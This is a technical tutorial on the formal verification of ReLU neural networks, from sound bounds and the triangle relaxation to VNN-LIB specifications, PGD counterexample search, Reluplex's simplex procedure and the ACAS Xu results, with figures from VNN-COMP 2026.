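# Verifying neural networks with sound bounds: from Reluplex to CROWN and β-CROWN

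## What is proved, and what a sound over-approximation is

Neural-network verification uses mathematical proof to settle whether a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. A verifier is a program that takes the network and the requirement and tries to prove the requirement or find an input that breaks it. Much of the work concerns networks for safety-critical machinery, such as aircraft and cars, and image classifiers, whose output can change when someone alters a picture very slightly. The field has standard file formats and an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on its latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran every tool in that round on standard cloud hardware.

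The usual alternative is testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tried. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) study ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks each read five numbers, including the distance and speed of an intruding aircraft, and recommend a turn or no turn. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Because the inputs are real numbers, these tested only isolated points in a five-dimensional continuum, and a network could still go wrong anywhere between them.

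Deliberately searching for errors narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) tested a classifier of handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong attack, which follows the network's gradient towards a mistake, found errors on 39.22% of the test images. The exact share of images for which an error existed was 48.98%, so the attack missed errors on almost one test image in ten.

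### The network, the property and the margin

A feed-forward ReLU network alternates two operations. Write a⁽⁰⁾ = x for the input. Layer k forms weighted sums,

z⁽ᵏ⁾ = W⁽ᵏ⁾a⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ᵏ⁾,

where the weights W⁽ᵏ⁾ and biases b⁽ᵏ⁾ are numbers that training has fixed, and then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each entry to get a⁽ᵏ⁾. Each entry belongs to one neuron, and z is that neuron's pre-activation. The last layer stops at the weighted sum. Without the ReLUs the whole network would collapse into a single linear function, and checking it would be easy. The difficulty comes from the bend at zero.

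Two neurons are enough to show most of what follows. The example network is

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both in [−1, 1].

Its pre-activations are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and its output is a1 + a2.

A property (or specification) consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must satisfy throughout it. The most common property is local robustness, which requires a classifier to keep the correct class c for every image within a distance ε of a given image. For each rival class j, the margin f is the score of c minus the score of j, so the network scores c above j exactly where f is positive. Subtraction is linear, so one can append it to the network as an extra output layer. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does this to reduce verification to a single standard task, showing that the minimum of f over the region is positive.

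Two properties of N will serve as test cases for every method.

- P is the claim that N ≤ 2.5. Its margin is 2.5 − N.
- Q is the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5. Its margin is N − x1 + 0.5.

(Strictly, both would also hold with a margin of exactly zero. Both margins turn out to have a minimum of 0.5, so the borderline case does not arise.)

### Why a loose bound is safe

Let f\* be the true minimum of the margin f over the input region. Every tested input x gives f(x) ≥ f\*, so testing can only bound f\* from above. A proof requires a lower bound L ≤ f\*. If L is positive, then f\* is positive too, and the property holds everywhere in the region. If L is zero or negative, we can't tell from L alone whether f\* is positive.

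For P, the input (0.5, 0.5) gives N = 1 and a margin of 1.5, so f\* is at most 1.5. If a crude method can establish only that N never exceeds 3, then L = −0.5. These bounds show only that f\* lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the method fails to prove P even though P is true. But a lower bound that is too low can never prove a false property, because if P were false, f\* would be zero or less, and so would L, which is no larger than f\*.

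Most lower bounds in this field come from over-approximation, also called relaxation. The set of all combinations of inputs, pre-activations and outputs that the network can produce has an awkward shape because of the bends. A verifier replaces it with a simpler set that contains all of it and possibly more, then minimises the margin over that larger set. Enlarging a set cannot raise the minimum, so the result is a valid lower bound L. However, the minimum may occur at a combination that the network never produces, which would not be a counterexample. If L is too low to prove the property, the relaxation may be too loose or the property may be false, and the bound alone does not show which.

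A verifier can therefore give three answers: proved, counterexample and unknown. Software often labels the first two in a way that confuses newcomers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice ask for an input that violates the property. "Unsat" therefore means that no such input exists and the property holds, while "sat" means that the verifier has found a counterexample.

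A verifier is sound if it answers "proved" only when the property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends in a proof or a counterexample, and incomplete if it may stop at "unknown". Katz and colleagues also require a sound verifier's counterexamples to be real, but a false counterexample matters less because anyone can check one by running the network on it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier that runs out of time behaves like an incomplete one, although a longer deadline will let it settle more cases. These definitions assume exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues ran their solver in floating point for speed and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

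Loose bounds can make a verifier certify much less robustness than a network has. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues compared the exact size of the smallest harmful perturbation with the best lower bound from the incomplete verifiers of the time. When they measured a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel, the bound was less than half the true value. At that ratio, a network that withstood changes of up to 0.1 would have been certified for less than 0.05.

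### Stable neurons, unstable neurons and the number of cases

Suppose a verifier has proved that a neuron's pre-activation z stays between l and u over the whole input region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output a equals z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and a = 0. In both cases the neuron is stable and its ReLU is linear over the region. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because the ReLU's bend at z = 0 lies between the bounds.

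Fixing every unstable neuron as "on" or "off" makes the network linear. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) shows that finding an input that has this pattern and violates the property is then a linear program, a system of linear constraints that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. With n unstable neurons, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns to check.

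Both pre-activations of N range over exactly [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the diagonals of the input square and cut it into four triangles.

| Neurons that are on | Part of the square | N | Minimum of 2.5 − N | Minimum of N − x1 + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | right | 2·x1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first only | top | x1 + x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second only | bottom | x1 − x2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
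| neither | left | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The four formulas combine into N = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), which makes the minima easy to check. N reaches its maximum of 2 along the edge x1 = 1, so the minimum margin of P is 0.5. N − x1 is never negative and is zero only at the origin, where the margin of Q has its minimum, also 0.5. Both minima are positive, so both properties hold.

The number of linear pieces is at most 2ⁿ, and often far smaller. For example, three neurons have eight on/off patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the order of m^((ℓ−1)d) pieces for a network with d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most m neurons each. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is 50³⁰, or about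 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. Its 300 neurons have roughly 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns. Both numbers are too large for a computer to check every case.

It helps far more that most neurons in a realistic query are stable. In one convolutional digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that on average only about 312 were unstable when each pixel could change by up to 0.1. They also compared two differently trained networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One averaged 121 unstable neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to verification time than the total size of the network, and it depends on the input region and the training as much as on the architecture.

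### What the hardness result implies

Probably no algorithm can avoid the case analysis for every network. Katz and colleagues argued in an appendix that deciding whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A "yes" answer to this question corresponds to a counterexample. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and a question in NP is NP-complete if every other question in NP reduces to it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete question, and most researchers believe that none exists.

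The proof builds a network from a logical formula. In 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, a formula is a list of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and a solution makes at least one term in every clause true. If the terms q1, q2 and q3 are 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3) is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network adds up these values for all clauses, and the verifier checks whether any input makes the total equal the number of clauses. Such an input is a solution of the formula, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

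In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in the original argument. Network inputs are real numbers, and the construction meant to force them close to 0 or 1 also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues had also used the violating input itself as the certificate, without showing that a short one always exists. The on/off pattern of the ReLUs works as a certificate instead, because one linear program can check it. The same argument shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The repaired theorem is also stronger, because hardness already holds for networks with a single layer and a single output.

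NP-completeness concerns the worst case over all networks, and the networks built in the 3-SAT construction are nothing like trained ones. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs, the deepest nesting of case splits that Katz and colleagues report is 69, though some of their queries timed out. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the worst-case hardness does not depend on weights lining up exactly, because it survives small random noise. Soltanalian builds networks whose answer is clear by a margin that grows in proportion to the number of clauses, enough to outweigh the combined effect of small noise on every weight. On the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve all NP problems in polynomial time, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on noisy versions of every network. As Soltanalian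 notes, this does not imply that typical trained networks are hard to verify, which remains an empirical question.

### The triangle relaxation

Since exact case analysis may be unaffordable, a verifier needs a good over-approximation of an unstable neuron. Between l and u the graph of the ReLU consists of two straight pieces, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with those three corners. Two of its sides lie along the graph and give a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The third joins (l, 0) to (u, u). It has slope u/(u − l) and passes through zero at z = l, so the full set of constraints is

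a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Ehlers used these constraints in 2017, and they have been the common reference point since. They are all linear, so if every unstable neuron is relaxed to its triangle, minimising the margin takes one linear program instead of 2ⁿ.

The triangle is loose only on its upper side. The gap is greatest at z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). For the two neurons of N, l = −2 and u = 2, so each upper line is a ≤ z/2 + 1. At the input (0, 0), the relaxation therefore admits a1 = a2 = 1 and an output of 2, while the network computes 0. With wider bounds of [−4, 4], the gap at z = 0 would be 2 for each neuron, and the triangle would be looser but still sound. If the bounds were too narrow, the triangle would exclude values the network can produce, and the relaxation would be unsound. This is why much of a verifier's work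 goes into computing the intermediate bounds l and u.

Given l and u, the triangle is the tightest convex over-approximation of a single neuron on its own. Tjeng and colleagues note that one can add constraints by using the fact that z is a weighted sum of earlier values. P requires an upper limit on N, so it depends on the line a method chooses above each ReLU, whereas Q requires a lower limit and depends on the bound chosen below.

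Reluplex (2017) verifies small networks exactly. CROWN (2018) computes bounds by passing linear functions through the layers, and α-CROWN (2020–21) tunes the slopes of those functions. β-CROWN (2021) extends the same bounds to split cases.

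## Writing down the property and searching for a counterexample

Before a verifier computes any bounds, someone has to state the property, which consists of a region of inputs x and a condition on the network's output F(x). People usually express both with linear constraints (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

### The common kinds of property

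For local robustness, the region is usually an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image x̂, which contains every image x with |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i. Despite its name it is a box, because each pixel varies independently within its own interval. If c is the correct class and sⱼ(x) is the score for class j, every margin must be positive:

fⱼ(x) = s_c(x) − sⱼ(x) > 0 for every x in the box and every rival class j.

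With ten classes there are nine margins, and a proof must cover all nine. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness differently, as requiring that ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖F(x) − F(x̂)‖ ≤ δ. The two definitions can give different results. If the top two scores are close, a change smaller than δ can swap them, while a confident classifier's scores can change by much more than δ without changing the class.

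For a controller, engineers usually choose the region as a box of physical states, l ≤ x ≤ u, and the output condition is a set of linear inequalities, A·F(x) ≤ b. In ACAS Xu, for example, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

Such a condition constrains one output and leaves open where the machine goes next. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, therefore join the controller π, a model g of the system's motion and a function V into one large computation. If V is zero at the target state x\* and positive everywhere else, the system is stable when V falls at every step:

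V(x) − V(g(x, π(x))) > 0 for every x ≠ x\*.

This is again one margin over a region, but it is exactly zero at the target, so the verifier has to allow a small tolerance there. The state can also leave a box even if V falls everywhere inside it. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe instead uses a region of the form V(x) < c, which a state cannot leave while V keeps falling. In that benchmark, g is a small network that approximates the motion of a quadrotor, so the proof applies to a real quadrotor only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

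Other properties relate several inputs or several networks. Monotonicity in input i requires F(x′) ≥ F(x) whenever x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and the other inputs are equal. The output of the example network N never falls as x1 rises, but N is not monotone in x2, because N(0, −1) = 1 and N(0, 0) = 0. A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs, so a verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once. Equivalence of two networks F and G requires that |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ δ throughout a region, or that both always choose the same class. This property matters after a network is retrained or quantised (stored with fewer bits per number).

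### Merging the property into the last layer

The last layer computes the outputs as y = Wa + b, where a holds the values of the last hidden neurons. If the margin is linear in the outputs, f = r·y + d for some row of numbers r, and substitution gives

f = (rW)a + (r·b + d).

This is an ordinary output neuron with weights rW and bias r·b + d. For robustness, r is 1 at the correct class, −1 at the rival class and 0 elsewhere, so nine rival classes give nine such neurons. For P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5, the output weights change from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and the bias becomes 2.5.

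Merging can also tighten the bound. Suppose the correct class scores 2a + 1 and its rival scores 2a, with a between 0 and 3. Bounding the scores separately gives [1, 7] and [0, 6], so the lower bound on their difference is 1 − 6 = −5. The merged neuron computes the difference directly, so the terms in a cancel and the margin is exactly 1.

Q, the claim that N ≥ x1 − 0.5, also involves the input x1, which the last layer doesn't receive. An extra neuron a3 = ReLU(x1 + 1) can carry it forward. Since x1 is never below −1, this neuron is stable and equals x1 + 1, so the margin is a1 + a2 − a3 + 1.5. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses a similar method, with a connection that carries the inputs past the hidden layers to the output.

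Some conditions require only one of several margins to be positive. In the competition's object-detection benchmark, the property holds if at least one bounding box still predicts the right object. The overall margin is then the largest of the individual margins, which a few more neurons can compute too, because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q).

### What a local robustness proof leaves uncovered

A local proof covers one box around one image. Ideally a property would cover every input the network will receive in use, but as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, that set usually has no mathematical definition. The common substitute is a union of small regions around known examples, but a proof for a hundred test images doesn't cover the next one. Requiring robustness everywhere is impossible, because a classifier with continuous scores that assigns inputs to more than one class has inputs near a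 boundary where a tiny change flips the answer. Some researchers therefore require robustness only where the network is confident.

The box also covers only small changes to each input value. Shifting a picture by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, which is far outside any small ε. To cover shearing of handwritten digits, the Marabou team put a network that generates sheared images from a few numbers in front of the classifier, and stated the property over those numbers. The proof covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include every sheared digit. Similarly, in the safeNLP benchmark for text, each region is the smallest box around the numerical encodings of a sentence's generated variants, so a paraphrase that isn't among those variants may fall outside it.

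Finally, c is fixed before verification begins. If c is the network's prediction for x̂, the proof shows that the prediction is constant, but it may be wrong. If c is the human label and the network misclassifies x̂, then x̂ is a counterexample. Certified accuracy avoids this ambiguity by counting only images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust.

### ONNX and VNN-LIB

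In practice a verifier reads two files. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is a general format for trained networks, which stores the operations and their weights. VNN-LIB is a text format for the property. After a line giving the version, P looks like this in VNN-LIB 2.0:

```
(declare-network N
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
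(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line is the negation of P. VNN-LIB borrows its syntax from SMT-LIB, the standard language of general-purpose logic solvers, which look for values that make all the assertions true together. The file therefore has to describe a violation of P, so "unsat" means that P is proved. The user has to negate P by hand, which turns "and" into "or", because robustness requires all nine margins to be positive and a violation needs only one of them to be zero or less.

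Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) wrote *VNN-LIB 2.0* to fix serious gaps in version 1.0 of the format. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solvers came to accept incompatible variants. It had no way to specify whether numbers were 32-bit floating-point values or real numbers, and no mathematical definition of what a query meant. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output, so people had to merge two copies of a network into one file to state monotonicity. As a result, a solver could not easily reuse the bounds from one copy for the other.

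In version 2.0 a query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can constrain hidden values. The keyword `equal-to` marks two declarations as the same network, and `isomorphic-to` marks two networks with the same structure but different weights, so that a solver can transfer bounds between them. Every variable has a numeric type, and the type `real`, used in the example above, explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues also defined the meaning of every query and formalised the definitions in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that they are consistent.

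The meaning of a query depends on the network file, and the ONNX file format has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence without a formula. Roy and colleagues therefore list the information VNN-LIB requires about a network format and leave it to be supplied for each version of ONNX.

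All benchmarks in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in 2.0. One of these consists of 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools refuted all of them. On another 50 queries, about pairs of isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, the best tool proved 46 and refuted 4.

### Projected gradient descent

With the query in place, most verifiers first try to break the property, because a false property has no proof and any time spent on bounds would be wasted. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the box and repeats

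x ← clip(x − η · sign(∇f(x))).

The gradient ∇f measures how the margin changes with each input. Each step moves every input by a fixed amount η in the direction that lowers the margin, and "clip" moves any input outside its interval to the nearest endpoint. The search has normally found a counterexample if the margin is zero or less, but where the property allows equality, as in the claims about N, the margin must be negative. Each step takes about as much computation as one step of training on a single example.

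The claim N ≤ 1.5, with margin 1.5 − N, is false because N(1, 0) = 2. The search starts at (0.2, 0.1), where both neurons are on, N = 0.4, and the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0). With η = 0.5, the first step leads to (0.7, 0.1), where N = 1.4. The second step would lead to (1.2, 0.1), which clipping changes to (1, 0.1). This point is a counterexample, since N = 2 there.

The same search fails from (−0.5, 0.1) because both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and x never moves. This happens throughout the left-hand triangle, a quarter of the square, which is why PGD normally runs from many random starts. Even then, failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches only with PGD, found none of them, while the competition's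 winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45 in the benchmark's 60 instances.

### Proofs and refutations in VNN-COMP 2026

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182, so about 37% of its answers were counterexamples. More than half of the refutations (662) came from the safeNLP benchmark. Without it, the share of counterexamples falls to 25%.

Finding counterexamples was easier than proving that none exist. SuperSimple found 1,007 valid counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner. With the simple bounds it tries afterwards, it completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many as the winner.

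The 37% depends on which instances the people who propose benchmarks choose to include, so I would not read it as a failure rate for neural networks. For the vision-transformer benchmark, they removed images on which PGD found a counterexample within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each, and no tool found one for any of the remaining 200 instances.

### Proofs that answer the wrong question

A sound verifier can still prove the wrong property, and normalisation is a common cause. Many image networks expect each pixel value p, between 0 and 1, to be normalised as (p − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training data. If σ = 0.25 and the specification applies an intended pixel perturbation of 8/255 to the normalised values instead, the pixels change by only 2/255, and the proof covers a quarter of the intended range. The only sign of the error in the verifier's output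 may be a certified accuracy that seems too good. Making normalisation the first layer of the network avoids the error, because the specification can then use pixel values. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) reports that earlier specification languages generally could not include this step.

Leaving pixel ranges unclipped does less harm. If a pixel has the value 0.99 and ε is 0.03, the box extends to 1.02, above the maximum pixel value of 1. A proof over the larger box still holds for every valid image in it, but the verifier may return a counterexample that isn't a valid image. The same happens when a yes-or-no input is coded as 0 or 1 but the specification allows any value between them.

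| Mistake | Consequence | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| ε applied after normalisation instead of before | The proof covers the wrong range | Converting the box back to pixel values gives a different ε |
| Pixel range left unclipped | False alarms | The counterexample has pixels below 0 or above 1 |
| "And" instead of "or" between the rival classes | False proofs, since all rivals would have to win at once | The verifier "proves" robustness around a misclassified image |
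| Lower and upper limits swapped | The region is empty and every property holds | The verifier also "proves" the opposite property |
| Highest score taken as the decision where the network uses the lowest, as in ACAS Xu | The proof concerns a different decision | The specification and the network disagree on a sample input |
| Exported file differs from the network in use | The proof concerns another network | The two give different outputs for the same input |

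Most of these checks take a few minutes, and they are worth repeating whenever someone rewrites the specification, which happens often. According to *Vehicle* (2024), developers who combine a neural network with conventional software usually write the same specification three times, once for each of three tools.

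## Solving small networks exactly: Reluplex, Marabou and mixed-integer programming

A property may still be false when the search for a counterexample fails, but an exact solver can settle the question. The most direct exact method checks the on/off patterns one at a time. For P, the claim that N ≤ 2.5, this takes four linear programs, which give maximum values for N of 2, 2, 2 and 0. None exceeds 2.5, so P holds.

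With 300 unstable neurons instead of two, the list would be too long to finish. Practical exact solvers reach the same answer while examining only a small part of the list. Reluplex and its successor Marabou add rules for ReLUs to an algorithm for linear programs. Mixed-integer programming encodes the network as a problem for a general-purpose optimiser, with one yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron.

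### Simplex with ReLU pairs

Reluplex extends simplex, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It uses only the first phase of simplex, which looks for any values that satisfy all the constraints. The query negates the property, so such values would be a counterexample.

Simplex stores a lower limit, an upper limit and a current value for every variable. It also stores a set of linear equations, the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of the non-basic variables. All values start at zero, which satisfies the equations but may violate some of the limits. Two operations repair the violations:

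- An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it, so the equations still hold.
- A pivot makes a basic variable non-basic and a non-basic one basic, by solving an equation for the second variable and substituting the result into the other equations. No value changes, but an update can now change the first variable directly.

If a basic variable is outside its limits, simplex pivots it with a non-basic variable that still has room to move in the right direction. If there is no such variable, the constraints contradict each other and the answer is "unsat". If every value is within its limits, the answer is "sat".

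A ReLU does not fit into a tableau because it isn't linear. Katz and colleagues therefore represent each neuron by two variables, its pre-activation z and its output a. The tableau links z to the previous layer and a to the next layer, but it doesn't link z to a. During the search, their values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, for example with z = 0 and a = 0.5.

Reluplex brings all variables within their limits, then repairs any pair that violates a = max(0, z). If a is non-basic, Reluplex can update it to max(0, z). If z is non-basic, Reluplex can update it to a. If both are basic, Reluplex first pivots one of them. A repair may push another variable outside its limits, in which case the simplex steps start again. Reluplex returns "sat" only when all variables are within their limits and every pair satisfies a = max(0, z).

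### A query solved without a split

The paper's own example has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

z1 = x, z2 = −x, y = a1 + a2.

The network outputs |x|, which equals x when x is not negative. The query is whether an input in [0, 1] can produce an output in [0.5, 1]. The input 0.5 obviously does, but Reluplex has to search for a solution.

Each equation gets an auxiliary variable that must equal zero:

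s1 = z1 − x, s2 = z2 + x, s3 = y − a1 − a2.

These three are the first basic variables. The table shows the values after each step.

| Step | x | z1 | a1 | z2 | a2 | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s3 = 0.5 |
| Pivot s3 with a1, reset s3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | z1 and a1 disagree |
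| Update z1 to match a1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s1 = 0.5 |
| Pivot s1 with x, reset s1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | s2 = 0.5 |
| Pivot s2 with z2, reset s2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The search worked backwards from the required output to an input that produces it, without having to fix in advance whether any neuron was on or off. The choice of pivot mattered in the last step, because pivoting s2 with z1 instead would have moved z1 back to 0 and broken the first pair again.

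### Late splits, tighter bounds and conflicts

Repairs can repeat endlessly, and they cannot prove on their own that no solution exists. At some point Reluplex has to split a neuron into two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Splitting every neuron at the start would amount to full enumeration, so Katz and colleagues counted the repairs to each pair and split only when the count reached five, a threshold they chose by experiment. This rule also guarantees that the search ends, at least in exact arithmetic, because simplex always finishes under a suitable pivot rule, each pair allows a limited number of repairs, and there are finitely many neurons to split.

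Bound tightening makes many of the splits unnecessary. Suppose a row of the tableau is v = c1·w1 + c2·w2 + …, where v is basic. Then v is smallest when each w with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each w with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. If this value is higher than the current lower limit of v, it becomes the new lower limit. The solver tightens the upper limit in the same way. If the new limits mean that a neuron must always be on or always be off, the solver doesn't need to split on it.

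This is enough to prove P without a split. The query is for an input with N > 2.5. Each output a1 and a2 is at most 2, because z1 and z2 are. If a1 + a2 exceeds 2.5, then a1 must exceed 0.5, so the first neuron is on. The same argument shows that the second is on. With both on, the output is z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. This contradicts N > 2.5, so P holds. The requirement N > 2.5 ruled out three of the four patterns before any search.

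Larger networks benefit in the same way. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds often fixed all the others. Tightening takes time, so they tightened bounds for one variable after every pivot and for the whole tableau only once every few thousand pivots.

When a variable's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the solver can rule out the current case. Conflict analysis, a standard technique in logic solvers, then identifies which splits caused the contradiction. Suppose the solver has made eight nested splits and finds a contradiction that follows from the first five. Splits six, seven and eight played no part, so the solver can undo them without trying their other halves. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in VNN-COMP 2026, builds on the same family of techniques.

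### The ACAS Xu study

ACAS Xu was originally a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory for it. The 45 networks that could replace it take up less than 3 MB. Each network is for one combination of fixed values for two of the system's seven inputs. These are the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine. Each network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

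Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with existing solvers on two of these networks. They posed eight simple queries, each asking whether one output could reach a given value, with a four-hour limit per query. Of the four SMT solvers tested, CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each.

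All eight queries in this comparison had solutions, so it tested only how fast the programs find an example, not how fast they prove that none exists. It also gave Gurobi a weak encoding of the ReLUs, with a very large constant in place of bounds on the neurons. Gurobi's logs showed that it was fast whenever it could avoid splitting and timed out otherwise, as one would expect with such an encoding.

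The main study checked ten properties in 171 runs. Times and splits are totals over all runs that finished.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours | Splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timeouts | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23.0 | 372,903 |
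| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 | 52,080 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
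| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | timeout | – | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

Reluplex proved 130 instances, refuted 36 and timed out on 5. The finished runs took about ten days and three million splits in total, or between three and four splits per second. Splits were slow because each could set off a long series of pivots. The number of splits was still tiny compared with the roughly 10⁹⁰ on/off patterns of 300 neurons.

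Proofs took much longer for larger input regions. Property 3 restricts the intruder to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and to a narrow angle ahead, and proving it took about 11 minutes per network on average. Property 1 allows any angle and any distance above about 56,000 feet, and each of the 41 proofs took 2.7 hours on average. In a local robustness test on a single network, proving that the advisory never changed around one test point took 6 seconds when each input could vary by 0.01 and four hours when it could vary by 0.1.

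The 35 counterexamples to property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, since the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant. The property itself was wrong. The counterexample to property 8, however, revealed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table. Signs of it had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

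### ACAS Xu in 2026

VNN-COMP still uses the ten properties, but checks the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 instances. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within the time limit of 116 seconds per instance, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. These instances include the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

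Some of this progress comes from hardware, because all three winners ran on a machine with a GPU. But nnenum, which ran only on CPUs, solved 183 instances, although it gave one wrong answer. The first 45 instances in the published times all hold. PyRAT proved each in less than 3 seconds, while nnenum needed between 1 and 78 seconds. The whole benchmark now fits into six hours, less than Reluplex spent on property 3 alone.

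SuperSimple, the basic tool that combines an attack with simple bounds and never splits, solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu instances, so about half of the benchmark doesn't need an exact method. The other half still requires case analysis, but the benchmark no longer separates the best verifiers. It remains useful for checking that a new tool works and as a source of harder queries, such as those about pairs of isomorphic networks.

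### Marabou

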